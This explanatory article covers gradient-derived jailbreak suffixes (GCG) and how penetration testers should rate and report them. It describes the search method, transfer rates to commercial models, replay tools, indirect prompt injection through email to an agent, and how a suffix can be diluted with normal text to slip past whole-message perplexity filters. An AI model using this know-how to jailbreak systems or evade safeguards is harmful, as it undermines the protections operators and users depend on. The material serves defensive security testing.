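# Gradient-derived jailbreaks in penetration test reports: attacker realism, severity and remediation

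## Optimised suffixes and how they enter a penetration test report

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The owner hires testers to look for weaknesses that a criminal could use and to write a report listing each one with evidence and a recommendation. Many tested systems now contain a large language model, a program that continues text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Testers try to jailbreak these systems by finding an input that makes the model produce what its safeguards should prevent.

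Most jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, with someone inventing a role for the model to play or leading up to the request over several messages. A different kind became practical in 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) showed that an automatic search could produce a string which, when appended to a request, made the model answer where it would otherwise refuse. Such a string is called an optimised suffix, and it usually reads as gibberish. A product owner may find one hard to interpret in a report, because it proves that the safeguards can fail but comes from a procedure that looks more like research than crime.

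### How the search works

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, leaves the request alone and changes only the tokens after it. The program scores each change by how likely it makes the model to open its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun this way tends to go on to answer the request. The target includes the restatement because a search that rewarded only the word "sure" could succeed with a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless. Zou and colleagues did not target a full harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a search aimed at one of them would yield a suffix that worked for only that request.

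The score, or loss, is

L(x) = −log p(t | x)

where x is everything the model reads (the operator's instructions, the request and the suffix), t is the target opening, and p(t | x) is the probability that the model produces that opening. At a probability of 1% the loss is about 4.6, at 50% about 0.7, and it approaches zero as the opening becomes certain.

Lowering the loss is awkward because tokens are discrete. Each position in the suffix holds one token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and trying every replacement at every position would take too long. The program instead uses gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of the input, to estimate which replacements look promising at each position. These estimates are rough because swapping a token is a large change. The program therefore draws a random batch of the promising swaps, runs the model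 on each one, measures the true loss and keeps the best, then repeats the process with new gradients. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, 500 rounds of 512 candidates each, one suffix takes about 256,000 evaluations of the model.

This loss does not reward readable text, so the optimised suffix is gibberish. It has high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defences easily detect such suffixes. They were presenting a rival method that produces coherent text, so they had a reason to stress this weakness.

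A single suffix can also work on many requests if the search adds up the losses over several of them. Zou and colleagues computed one suffix over 25 requests on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights, the numbers set by training). The suffix worked on 98% of 100 requests that the search had not used, and the same procedure on Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 84%. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), some suffixes generalise to unseen requests much better than others, so a single suffix in a report may not be typical.

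Each round of the search computes a gradient by working backwards through the model's layers, which requires the weights. Scoring the candidates also requires the probability of the target opening, but an ordinary chat window returns only text. GCG is therefore a white-box attack, a type that the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes as assuming full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Microsoft's red team notes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that most commercial AI systems do not give full access to the model, so most outsiders have only black-box access.

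A black-box attacker, who cannot inspect the target model, can still use suffixes. They can run GCG on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hope that the string transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Random search can also find suffixes without gradients, as in work by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion described in the documentation of garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models. An unreadable string in a product's logs therefore does not prove that anyone computed a gradient.

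### What a finding contains

Testers report each weakness as a separate finding. OWASP's *Reporting*, part of a widely used guide to testing web applications, lists what a finding should contain: a reference number and title, the likelihood, the impact, an overall risk level, a description that lets an engineer repeat the attack, and steps to fix the weakness. Its likelihood factors are how easy the weakness is to exploit, whether working exploit code exists, what access the attacker needs, and what motive an attacker would have. Impact is severity in the narrow sense of how bad a successful attack would be. Some scoring systems also count likelihood as part of severity, which makes their scores hard to compare.

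An optimised suffix raises some likelihood factors and lowers others. The string is itself a working exploit, and anyone who has it can paste it into a chat window. Making the string, however, takes a model's weights, computing time and some skill. A tester who writes "easy to exploit" or "hard to exploit" has to say whether the rating describes using the string or making it.

OWASP's *How to write an application security finding* asks the tester to justify the severity rating, offer alternative remedies with the effort each would take, and discuss the risk that would remain. The client decides how to handle the risk. An earlier edition of OWASP's testing guide, the *WSTG*, treats the reported severities as an input to the client's risk management, because the tester does not know what threats the organisation faces or how much an attack would harm it.

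These conventions grew up around web applications. In July 2026 the OWASP guide still had no dedicated guidance on applications built on language models, according to Good First Issue's *Proposal* (2026), a contributor's request for a new chapter. Language models complicate the evidence because the same input may succeed once and fail the next time. cph-sec's *Reporting and Communication*, a chapter in a practitioners' handbook, therefore calls for the exact prompt, the model and its settings, the number of attempts and successes, and the unedited output.

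The unedited output matters because an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the replies are judged. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on small and mid-sized open models and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, in two ways. They first counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, then had GPT-4o, a stronger model, judge whether each reply was harmful. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate was 93.3% by the refusal-phrase count and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, but the gap is so large that a client cannot interpret a success rate without knowing who or what judged the replies. GCG's loss contributes to the gap because it rewards a compliant opening whether or not a useful answer follows.

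### Three routes into a report

A tester can compute a suffix on the client's model, compute it on a surrogate and send it to the product, or replay one that somebody else computed. The string may look similar in all three cases, but the findings support different claims.

Computing a suffix on the client's own model requires the weights, which the tester can get either from the client or by downloading them if the model is public. A successful attack shows that the model has inputs that jailbreak it and that someone with the weights can find them. If the weights are public, anyone could compute a suffix the same way, but if the client lent the tester a private model, the tester had access that no outsider has. The result may also apply only to the model and not to the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate the two because a product adds filters, databases and other components to its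 model, so an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the whole product.

A tester can compute a suffix using the gradients of a local surrogate model, then send it to the interface of a deployed application. The PyPI package *nanoGCG-redteam* is built for this. The test therefore includes any instructions, filters and document retrieval the owner has added. Success is direct evidence about the product, and it shows that an attacker with a downloaded model and an ordinary account could do the same. The success rate of such transfer varies greatly between targets. A failure is harder to interpret, because another surrogate or a longer search might have produced a string that worked.

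The easiest way to test optimised suffixes is to have a scanner replay them from a stored list. In the scanner garak, the probe that runs the GCG search is off by default, and the probe that replays a stored list is on. The replay probe attaches each of the list's 13 suffixes to two requests, making 26 prompts. A tester who runs garak with its default settings will therefore report on optimised suffixes without having run an optimisation. Promptfoo, another testing tool, can generate suffixes, but Promptfoo's *Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG)* advises that the method suits dedicated research better than routine testing.

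A hit from a stored list deserves attention because an attacker needs only to copy the string. A clean result shows only that the stored strings failed on the requests tested. In AVID (2026), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, Liquid AI's model LFM2-24B-A2B passed all 26 of garak's stored prompts, which combine 13 old strings with two requests. This result does not show whether a search run on that model would find a string that works.

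If a test record doesn't identify the target model, readers may be unable to tell why a suffix failed. *Auxiliary Attacks*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT, demonstrates a stored suffix computed on the small model Phi-3-mini. In the printed run, from 12 December 2025, the target refused after two attempts. The code takes its target from the user's configuration, so a reader cannot be sure that the target was Phi-3-mini. The suffix may have failed on the model it was computed for or failed to transfer to another.

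Reporting standards already have a place for part of this information. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting* page has separate headings for weaknesses found by scanners and those identified manually, and a section for the steps that confirmed each weakness. For an optimised suffix, the report should also state where the string came from, which model the search ran on, and whether the test ran against the bare model or the complete product.

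### Three invented products and two invented findings

The same three products serve as test cases from here on. All are invented, as are the findings and their numbers.

- **Product A** is a shop's support chatbot. It runs on a closed model, which the shop rents from a supplier and cannot inspect. Any visitor to the website can use it, and all it can do is answer in text.
- **Product B** is an internal assistant for a company's employees. It runs on a public open-weight model that the company has not modified, so anyone can download an exact copy of the weights.
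- **Product C** is an agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and can send mail. A stranger who writes to the company puts text in front of the model without ever logging in.

C is open to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads on behalf of someone else. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a scammer hides instructions in an email to make an assistant output a malicious link.

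In the invented test, the tester downloads the model behind B, uses it to compute suffix S, and appends S to one request that all the products should refuse. The tester sends the request with S fifty times each to B and A, starting a new conversation each time. The search for S ran on B's own model, which served as a surrogate for A's. The tester also writes conversation M, eight turns in plain language that lead up to the same request, and runs all of it fifty times on A. The tester does not try S or M on C.

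| Finding | Product | Successes | Share of attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix S | A | 3 of 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| Suffix S | B | 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Conversation M | A | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |

The Wilson intervals give the range of underlying success rates consistent with the results of fifty attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. On A, the plain-language conversation clearly works more often than the suffix. Even a 6% success rate won't stop someone who can retry for free, because twelve attempts at that rate give a better than even chance of at least one success.

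The client has to judge who would attempt these attacks and how much harm a success would do. Finding S required a gradient search, but anyone who obtains a copy can use it without repeating the search. M required patience and ordinary English. A successful attack on A produces text on the screen of the person who asked for it, while a similar failure on C could expose customer records or send mail in the company's name. The client can then fix the weakness, accept it in a recorded decision with a review date, or keep the result as evidence about the model's robustness.

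## Whether a real attacker would compute a suffix

The likelihood rating of a suffix finding depends on who might carry out the attack. A plausible attacker has a goal that the attack would serve and no easier way to achieve it. They have access to the product and, for a gradient search, to the weights of some model. They also have the necessary skill, or a tool that makes up for a lack of it, and a budget that covers the computing time and the hours of work.

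Several of these conditions come from an older dispute over image recognition. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model err. They wanted any paper claiming a security threat to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the model, which inputs the attacker can submit, and whether the attacker or defender moves first. Most of the defences they surveyed guarded against small changes to an image, often on the grounds that a person would not notice them. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attacker would need the change to be invisible.

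An optimised suffix is more realistic by this standard. The attacker writes the whole input and only has to keep the request in it, just as a spammer only has to keep the advertisement. On products A and B, the attacker has no human reader to deceive, so gibberish doesn't hinder the attack unless the owner filters for it. On product C, an employee may open the same email, and a line of nonsense could reveal the attack.

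A defender who has seen a published suffix can block it or train the model against it. An attacker who computes a new suffix against the current model acts after those defenses are in place, so the defender has to prepare for suffixes that nobody has seen yet.

A small cost model helps with the alternatives. Suppose a method costs F to prepare and c for each attempt, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Then

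expected cost of one success = F + c/p

An attacker who values success at V will attack only if some method costs less than V, and will then pick the cheapest. A gradient search has a high F, while a plain-language conversation has a low F and a c that is mostly typing time.

### The sceptical argument

Sceptics argue that attackers use the easiest method that works, and that plain language is easier than a gradient search. They conclude that no real attacker would compute a suffix like S, so a product owner should spend the money elsewhere.

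The stop sign is the best-known example of an attack that is easier without machine learning. Researchers had altered signs so that an image classifier would misread them, and many papers cited the danger to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Similarly, they say that drivers who want to defeat traffic cameras can use a clear spray that overexposes the photograph, which is simpler than computing an adversarial number plate.

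Gilmer and colleagues also tried a crude attack that used no model weights or training data. They drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and submitted the images to a model with the best defence then known against small changes. The median number of tries before the model made an error was six.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems. They told a conference in February 2023 that they had found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. From the rest, they published screenshots of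 100 evasive pages, whose makers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

Apruzzese and colleagues' third source was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. Which attack took less effort depends on whether one counts queries or working hours, and they complain that researchers almost never count the hours in their papers.

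All of this evidence predates GCG, and none of it concerns jailbreaks. Phishing detectors and spam filters also give an attacker less feedback than a chatbot does. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers and a delayed verdict, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change helped. A visitor to product A sees the chatbot's reply within seconds and knows whether the attempt worked.

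Microsoft's red team applied the slogan to language models. The second of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that an attacker doesn't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. In their experience, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They also say that gradient methods take a lot of computing time, and that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than suffixes do. They give no success rates or forum counts, so both comparisons are the judgement of people who have tested more than 100 products.

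None of their five case studies used gradients. In one, the team overlaid harmful instructions on an image, and a model that refused the same request as text usually complied. In another, they persuaded a model to play a scammer and connected it to speech software to build an automated phone scam. The other three concern a chatbot's replies to a distressed user, gender bias in generated images, and an outdated video component that let a malicious file reach internal servers. Only the image and the scam are jailbreaks, so the case studies provide little evidence of how plain language compares with a suffix. They do show how often the easiest way to attack a product avoids the model's refusals altogether.

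Bullwinkel and colleagues' red-team cases also cannot independently confirm that real adversaries would choose the same methods, because the team chose those methods partly on that expectation. Later papers often repeat the claim without adding evidence, so a client who meets it in several places may be reading the same evidence again. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about systems that detect network intrusions, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. Its source is Apruzzese and colleagues, and the claim supports its case for a defence that adds almost no overhead.

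### One search, many users

The sceptical argument assumes that anyone who uses a suffix has to compute it. Every vandal who knocks over a stop sign has to do the work themselves, but an attacker can paste a suffix that somebody else has posted. For that attacker, F starts close to zero.

In the invented results for product A, suffix S worked on 6% of attempts, so someone who already has the string needs about 17 messages on average for one success. Conversation M worked on 40% of attempts but takes eight messages each time, so it needs an average of 20 messages per success. With samples of fifty, these averages are rough, and S could need anywhere from 6 to 50 messages and M from 15 to 29. The suffix may therefore be no more trouble than the conversation for someone who has copied both, but M takes much less work for someone who has neither.

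Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagreed with part of it, and his objection applies here. He argued that the number of inputs on which a model errs usually matters little for security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and reuse it on other models (transfer). A suffix that works nine times in ten on B is highly repeatable, however rare such strings are among all possible strings.

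The risk from copying still depends on people sharing suffixes, and Microsoft's observation about forums suggests that they mostly share handwritten jailbreaks. A reader can adapt a role-play to a new request or model by changing a few words, but someone whose copied suffix stops working has no idea which part to change. A tester should therefore say whether a working string is already public. Suffix S exists only in the tester's files and the client's report, so nobody else can currently paste it.

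### Less skill, and no gradients

Computing a suffix takes less skill than it did in 2023. A tester or attacker can install a package such as *nanoGCG-redteam* and run the search without understanding the mathematics. They still have to choose a surrogate, get the code to run on a rented machine, and check whether the replies are really harmful.

Coding agents, language models that write and run programs by themselves, can take over this kind of work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In one test, a smaller version of the model used public information about known browser flaws to combine them into a working attack. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this took 20 minutes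 of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Professional researchers supervised the agent, which may have kept the human time low. The test did not involve computing a suffix, but building a browser attack is harder than running a published search, so it would be surprising if an agent this capable could not run the search for someone with little training.

Cheap agents reduce the work of preparing both suffix and plain-language attacks, since an agent can also write and send conversations. They therefore change the comparison between the two methods less than one might expect. But they also let more people run a suffix search, so a report can no longer dismiss a suffix finding on the ground that only specialists could reproduce it.

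An attacker can produce an optimised input without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies a GCG-style attack to software that detects malicious files, and considers the objection that real adversaries would not use gradients. It models an attacker who follows the same procedure but picks candidate changes at random and keeps whichever does best. This attacker has to try more candidates, because they have no gradients to show which changes are promising. They also need some way to tell which candidate came closest, which an ordinary chat window hardly gives them. The relevant fact for a tester is that a search produced the string. A tester who rates the attack as unrealistic because "attackers don't compute gradients" overlooks attackers who search without them.

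### When the cheap method stops working

Plain language is cheaper only against products that it can jailbreak. Bullwinkel and colleagues write in their eighth lesson that jailbreaking most models is currently cheap, and that this explains why adversaries usually avoid expensive attacks. The explanation no longer applies if the cheap methods stop working. In the cost model, p for a conversation then falls towards zero, c/p grows without limit, and an attacker with a valuable enough goal looks for another method.

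Anthropic's tests give some evidence that products already differ in this way. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own model, Claude, with its safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that contrast. As the Japanese outlet ITmedia points out in *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, each percentage also comes from a different test condition, and the 100% belongs to a copy of GLM-5.3 whose weights Anthropic had altered. The fair comparison for a service like product A is the 64%, which came from a deceptive prompt that any user could type.

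Attackers may not turn to suffixes even when a product is hardened. An owner who has worked to block role-plays has probably also added filters, and a filter for improbable text, which can catch suffixes, is one of the easier ones to add. The attacker may do better with a longer conversation, a stolen account or a weakness in another component. A suffix becomes the natural choice only after simpler jailbreaks fail, but their failure is not enough to show that attackers would use one. A tester who makes that claim should show that a serious attempt in plain language failed and that a suffix succeeded on the same product.

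The likelihood rating of one finding can depend on another. While conversation M works 40% of the time on product A, few people have a reason to compute a suffix. If the shop blocks M and changes nothing else, finding S becomes more likely to matter than it was during the test.

### What the lack of known cases can show

Apruzzese and colleagues ended their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their caution is appropriate, and the reasons for it apply even more strongly to suffixes.

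A public record of an attack needs several things to go right. The owner has to keep logs of what users typed. Somebody has to notice the string and understand what it is. They then have to publish, which companies often prefer not to do. Call the chance of all this d. If attackers used suffixes n times, and the chance is the same each time, the probability that the public record contains no case is

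(1 − d)^n

After 100 uses, the chance of an empty record would be 37% if d were 1%, but less than one in 30,000 if d were 10%. An absence of reports is therefore informative only when combined with an estimate of d, and nobody has a good one. An owner who looks can easily spot gibberish, which raises d. But a database of harms mostly records what went wrong, and the person who reports an offensive answer may never learn what the attacker typed, which would lower d.

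The phishing data could also miss optimised attacks, because the company's experts looked at pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-optimised page would have made the detector confident that it was harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. Even if the 100 published pages were a fair sample and nobody had used gradients on any of them, that result would be compatible with attackers using gradients on up to about 3% of such pages.

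For work done entirely offline, d is zero. A person who downloads a model and attacks it on their own computer leaves no trace with any product owner, so incident databases cannot show whether this is common. They can only cover attacks on services, and the limited evidence there favours the sceptics, because the attacks that people have seen and described are mostly simple.

A client can act on a suffix finding without knowing exactly how likely a real attacker is to compute a suffix. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended image model and one that had been trained to resist a particular attack but was less accurate on ordinary images. The hardened model was the better choice only if attackers using that method were present at least 7.1% of the time. A client who can estimate even a rough threshold of this kind for a suffix finding needs to know only whether the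 likelihood is above or below it, which will be clear for many products.

### Holding the weights and attacking a service

Discussions of suffixes often fail to distinguish two kinds of attacker. One wants harmful text, such as instructions that a model would normally refuse to give, and doesn't care which model produces it. The other wants to make a particular company's product misbehave.

Someone who only wants text and can download an open-weight model has little use for a suffix, because they can change the model so that it stops refusing. After Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 this way, the model refused 6% of harmful requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. ITmedia reports that the computing for the alteration cost about $4,400 and that the model kept most of its abilities. Many people can avoid that cost because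 others have already posted altered copies of open-weight models on public sites. Tom's Hardware notes that a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes a great deal of computing power to run, which prevents some people from using it, though smaller models need less.

For someone who has a model's released weights, altering the model is a simpler attack than computing a suffix. The altered model answers every later request without any special string, whereas a suffix has to work again each time. This person matters to society and to the developer who released the weights, but has almost no bearing on a penetration test of somebody else's product, because they never touch that product.

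An attacker cannot change a service's weights and can only send it input, such as a suffix. If the service uses a closed model, the attacker has to compute the suffix on a surrogate and rely on it transferring. With a public open-weight model, they can run the search on the same weights, on their own hardware, for as long as they like. Anyone who knows or guesses the model's name then has white-box access to the most important part of the product, even though the owner may think of it as a black box because users see only a chat window. Product B is in this position.

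Working offline also removes a defence. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a social media site might ban a user the first time they upload a prohibited image, which makes it unrealistic to assume unlimited tries. Someone attacking B does the trial and error offline, then uses a finished string that works on about 90% of attempts, so they need 1.1 attempts on average. Limits on the number of messages would hamper a person trying out ideas on A but hardly affect this attacker.

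### Likely attackers of products A, B and C

For **product A**, a plausible attacker has to want something that only this chatbot can give. Harmful text as such is easier to get from an altered model. The remaining motive is mostly to embarrass the shop by getting its chatbot to produce something vile and publishing the screenshot. An attacker with free access and a low budget can do that with a conversation like M. A screenshot of an ordinary conversation also looks worse for the shop than one that shows the visitor pasting in a line of code-like nonsense. An attacker is unlikely to compute a suffix for A while M works. Somebody might paste in one that was already circulating, because trying it takes little effort, so a public string that works on A deserves a higher likelihood rating than S.

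**Product B** is the easiest of the three to attack with a gradient search, although few people have a reason to do so. Anyone can compute a suffix against its weights, but only employees, or someone with a stolen login, can submit it. An employee who wants text that B refuses to write can download the same model and alter it, away from the company's logs. A suffix is worth computing only if B holds something that the public copy lacks, such as confidential documents that its instructions tell it not to reveal. The report should therefore rate the technical difficulty as low and then consider what the company has connected to the assistant. If nothing is connected, the plausible attacker is a curious employee. If the model's refusals are all that protects sensitive files, a disgruntled employee has both the means and a motive, and a plain-language jailbreak could exploit the same weakness.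 ITmedia makes the related point that companies running open-weight models themselves cannot rely on a cloud provider's safeguards and have to maintain their own.

The attacker's motive is strongest with **product C**. Customer records and the power to send mail in the company's name are worth money, an attacker can't get them from a downloaded model, and a stranger can reach the agent by writing to it. That much gain could justify the effort of a gradient search, but easier methods also work well. Bullwinkel and colleagues extracted private data with handwritten injections in several operations, and they advise owners to assume that a model which reads untrusted input may produce any output. A criminal would sensibly begin with handwritten emails and turn to a computed string if those kept failing, provided that they could find a suitable surrogate and that no employee was likely to read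 the message first.

Suffix S would be of little use to an attacker on C. The tester optimised it to make a model begin answering one forbidden request, but this attacker wants the agent to look up a record or send a message, which calls for a different target and a new search. The results on A and B therefore don't show how likely an attack on C is. To estimate that, the tester would have to try handwritten injections on C first and, if those failed, compute a string for the action the attacker would want.

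## Whether the suffix works against the deployed product

A suffix computed on a surrogate threatens a product only if it transfers to the product's model and gets past any filters around that model. Published results on both points vary widely, so a tester can use them to set expectations but still has to test the suffix on the product itself.

### The first transfer results

Zou and colleagues made suffixes a commercial concern in 2023 by showing that they could transfer to closed models. They computed two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 harmful requests that they had not used to compute them. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

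| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row describes an attacker who tries up to four strings on each request: the three suffixes and a longer one that joins them. The joined string alone reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the longer input and replied with a request for clarification. Zou and colleagues scored PaLM-2 leniently, sampling eight replies to each input and counting a success if any complied. They suggest that the GPT models were easy targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output, which would make it an unusually good surrogate.

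A longer search sometimes made transfer worse. In the run on all four open models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the loss on the open models levelled off. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the models used in the search. A tester who wants a suffix for product A should therefore save suffixes from several stages of the search, since the one that works best on B's model may not work best on A.

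Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the transfer claim on 13 open models. They computed three suffixes from each of the same three combinations of source models and tried them on 25 requests. They classified the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. For each target model, they reported how much adding a suffix raised the success rate compared with the request alone.

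Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. The developers of these three had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of its replies are better. Meade and colleagues then computed suffixes directly on such models, but these did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

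Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were much easier to attack. One of them, Saferpaca-7B, gave harmful replies to 2.1% of requests on average across five safety benchmarks, yet suffixes from other models often worked on it. A product that refuses every harmful request in ordinary testing may therefore still be vulnerable to suffixes.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They dispute that GCG reliably finds widely transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes exist. They drew few conclusions about closed models, because a supplier may have quietly patched known suffixes or may run hidden filters. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), has a milder title and describes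 transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

Meade and colleagues probably underestimated transfer because they used the original Llama Guard as their judge. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared several judges with 2,000 hand-labelled replies and found that the original Llama Guard missed 52% of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed the same share in Meade and colleagues' tests, some of the increases they measured were actually about twice as large. Their result for the most resistant models probably stands, because doubling a rate near zero changes little.

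### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than the reverse. Llama 3.2 was the more strongly safety-trained of the two. Success also depended on the request and the suffix. A tester might therefore start with a surrogate that refuses firmly, although Meade and colleagues' results show that this does not guarantee transfer to other models that refuse firmly.

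Tan and colleagues measured the easier case, in which the search runs on the target itself. As judged by GPT-4o, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of the standard harmful requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. On requests for harmful code, the rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack. However, the three models come from three developers, and the search was small, with 200 rounds of 100 candidates. That is less than a tenth of the evaluations that Zou and colleagues' settings require. The rate on the largest model may be low partly because the search stopped too early.

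Success rates in Boreiko and colleagues' tests did not follow model size either. GCG succeeded on 1% of requests for Llama-3.2-1B, 24% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 28% for Llama-2-13B. The two papers report 39.9% and 1% for the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, but they used different requests, judges and search settings, and Boreiko and colleagues also put a safety-oriented system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before the request. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but the gap shows that a published rate for a model reveals little about a product built on it.

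Tan and colleagues also found that counting refusal phrases inflated the rate on Llama-3.2-1B, to 68.7%. Phrase counting failed almost completely on GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses a stock refusal. They then tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to widen the search. This raised the rate measured by refusal phrases to 73.6%, but the rate based on GPT-4o's judgments stayed about the same, so the change may have produced no additional harmful answers.

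*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of how this kind of counting goes wrong. A reply that repeats the target opening and then changes the subject counts as a success, while one that gives harmful instructions but adds that they are illegal can count as a refusal. Checking more than the start of each reply catches later refusals, but it also miscounts harmless disclaimers as refusals. A tester with fifty replies can avoid these errors by reading all of them.

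The most recent transfer figures come from prompt injection against agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes computed on the small open model Qwen3-4B against seven other models. On Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, suffixes made for a single task worked 24.4% of the time and universal suffixes 29.6%. Both kinds worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, single-task suffixes worked 1.9% of the time and universal ones 7.7%.

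This is the closest published evidence for product C, which the tester has not attacked. If C runs on a model with an open sibling, an attacker could use the sibling as a surrogate and might succeed far more often than the rates for unrelated models suggest. However, transfer failed between the two Llama 2 models, so using a surrogate from the same family does not guarantee success.

Boreiko and colleagues found stronger transfer to large models. They computed attacks on Llama-2-7B and sent the lowest-loss attempt for each of 50 requests to several GPT models and large open models. Success rates were high relative to the rate on Llama-2-7B itself, and lowest on the heavily safety-trained Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. One of their two methods adds a computed string and also wraps the request in a handwritten template, so the template may account for some of that method's transfer.

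Given these results, the 6% for suffix S on product A is plausible for a string from an unrelated surrogate. A suffix from another surrogate could do much better or fail completely. Some provider interfaces have also returned values such as token probabilities or the loss from a fine-tuning job, which can guide a search without the weights. Suppliers can withdraw these values, so a tester should record which ones the interface returned during the test.

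### Perplexity and its filters

A product owner can try to block suffixes by rejecting text with high perplexity. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. If every token had a probability of one in 100,000, as might happen in gibberish, the perplexity would be 100,000.

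A filter computes this score and blocks any message above a threshold. Scoring the whole message lets an attacker hide a suffix among ordinary words. If 80 tokens of normal text have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 100,000, the whole message scores only about 110. Better filters therefore slide a short window along the text and block the message if any window scores too high.

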